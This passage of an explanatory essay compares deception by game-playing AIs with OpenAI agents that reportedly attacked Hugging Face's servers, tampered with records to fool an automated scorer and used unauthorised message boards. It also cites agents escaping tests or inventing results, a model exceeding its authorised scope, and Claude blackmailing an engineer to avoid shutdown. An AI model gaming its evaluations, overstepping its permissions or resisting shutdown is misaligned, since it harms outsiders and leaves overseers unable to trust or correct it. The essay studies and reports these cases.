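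These agents matched the classic argument much more closely than any of the game systems did. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, they knew they weren't supposed to, and they tried to mislead the process that evaluated them. But they showed little of the patience that deceptive alignment requires, because they were trying to pass the current test rather than protect a distant goal from further training. In their reasoning, they also wrote openly about cheating and didn't seem to be trying to hide it. Whenever they gave a reason there for wanting to alter a record, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human.

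Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, attributes about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack was unusually large, but other agents have also misbehaved. According to The Decoder, the research organisation METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies escaped from a test, invented results or worked against their users' wishes. A list of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is unless it also includes the number of tasks that went normally.

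In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and reportedly showed more deception. Such press reports are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face investigation, in which outsiders read the transcripts.

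### From poker search to reasoning models

The game systems share people and ideas with these newer models. Noam Brown, who built Pluribus with Sandholm and worked on Cicero, later joined OpenAI and helped develop o1, a "reasoning model" introduced in 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, rewarding chains that lead to good results.

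According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, Brown had learned from poker how much it helps to let a program think before it acts. For years, laboratories had competed to build bigger poker strategies in advance. In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program lost to four professionals by 91 big blinds per thousand hands. Its successor, Libratus, which beat professionals two years later, also planned during the game. The slides present this alongside AlphaGo's reliance on search and then discuss language models.

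On the Imbue podcast, recorded soon after Cicero, Brown said that developers were spending more and more on training language models while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. He called this a big open question. OpenAI later addressed it with reasoning models, and Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces o1 as a combination of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning.

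Brown himself explained some of the connection's limits. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, he divided AlphaGo's development into three steps: learning from human games, thinking longer during play, and self-play. Language models had taken only the first two. Brown said that the defensive strategy self-play produces isn't useful outside two-player zero-sum games, and that using self-play on something like mathematics would produce very strange behaviour.

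Reasoning models therefore kept the step of thinking before acting, but not the form of practice that taught Pluribus to bluff. They also lack Cicero's separate planner, which chose the moves that its messages were about. Brown told Latent Space that many AI safety researchers had liked the planner because it made Cicero easy to steer and interpret, and that some had contacted him to suggest it as a route to safer AI. This is his own recollection, and the LessWrong threads were less enthusiastic. Still, the design that people later criticised for breaking promises had a safety advantage, because researchers could look up Cicero's plan in a way they can't with an ordinary language model.

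### Did the games reveal the cause?

Someone who took Pluribus as a warning would have predicted that AI systems trained to get results would mislead others when it helped. Language models have since misled others in games, and OpenAI's agents have tried to do so outside games. This fits the prediction, but the models may have behaved this way for other reasons.

Human writing is one possible source of this behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that language models are trained on poker books, forum discussions and expert commentary. Their training data also includes many stories about people who threaten, betray and pretend to forgive. A model told to win a war game can draw on all of this even if it was never rewarded for a successful lie. Duffy and colleagues did not train their models for Diplomacy, but the models still made and broke promises. The poker results also fit this explanation,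 because GPT-5.3 should not have been so easy to read if it had learned to bluff by practising against opponents who adapted, as Pluribus did.

The Hugging Face attack points more towards flawed rewards. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises, but they tried to get a passing score without solving them. Poker has no such gap between the score and the task. The robot hand that only appeared to hold a ball is a closer precedent, because it satisfied its evaluators without doing the task.

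However, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied what the agents did in July, not how they had learned to do it. Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If using the boards ever earned the agents better scores, training would have made them more likely to do so, but the investigation didn't cover that period.

Under the flawed-reward explanation, as with Pluribus, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, whether or not anyone had it in mind. But Pluribus's score measured exactly what its makers wanted, so Pluribus couldn't show what happens when the score measures the wrong thing and the system can detect that something is checking its work.

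Human text and flawed rewards could also both contribute. A model might learn from stories what faking a result looks like and then learn in training that faking earns reward. To separate the causes, a laboratory could give one model the same tests after it has learned from text, after its developers have trained it as an assistant, and after reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. If covert behaviour appeared mainly at the last stage, rewards would be the likelier cause. Duffy, O'Neill, Shi and their colleagues tested only finished models, so their results can't separate the two.

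### A different reaction

In 2026, alarm led to action. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

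Nothing similar followed AlphaStar, Pluribus or Cicero. The clearest difference is that the attack hit Hugging Face, whose servers had no part in the test, whereas everyone Cicero betrayed had chosen to play Diplomacy. OpenAI's agents had also gone against their developer's wishes, while DeepMind was delighted with what AlphaStar did, and Brown and Sandholm with what Pluribus did. OpenAI was also still training and releasing models, so there was work that could be stopped. Meta had finished its league games before it announced Cicero and had no plans to sell it.

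However, an AI can cause alarm without harming an outsider. *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), an AFP report that Fortune published in June 2025, opened with Claude blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. This happened in a test with an invented scenario and, as with Cicero, nobody was hurt. But Claude was a product that people used for ordinary work, and it had acted against the people in charge of it. The report could present this as a threat without first explaining the rules of a game.

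Outsiders also got access much sooner. OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt more than a thousand transcripts, along with the agents' written reasoning, and they published their report about six weeks after the attack. Park and colleagues had needed nine months with Cicero, and they had no record of its plans.

The reaction came mostly from companies, their employees and officials. They had already argued about the risks of chatbots for more than three years, so the attack alone can't explain why they moved so quickly. The wider public seems to have paid less attention, since most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of the attack.
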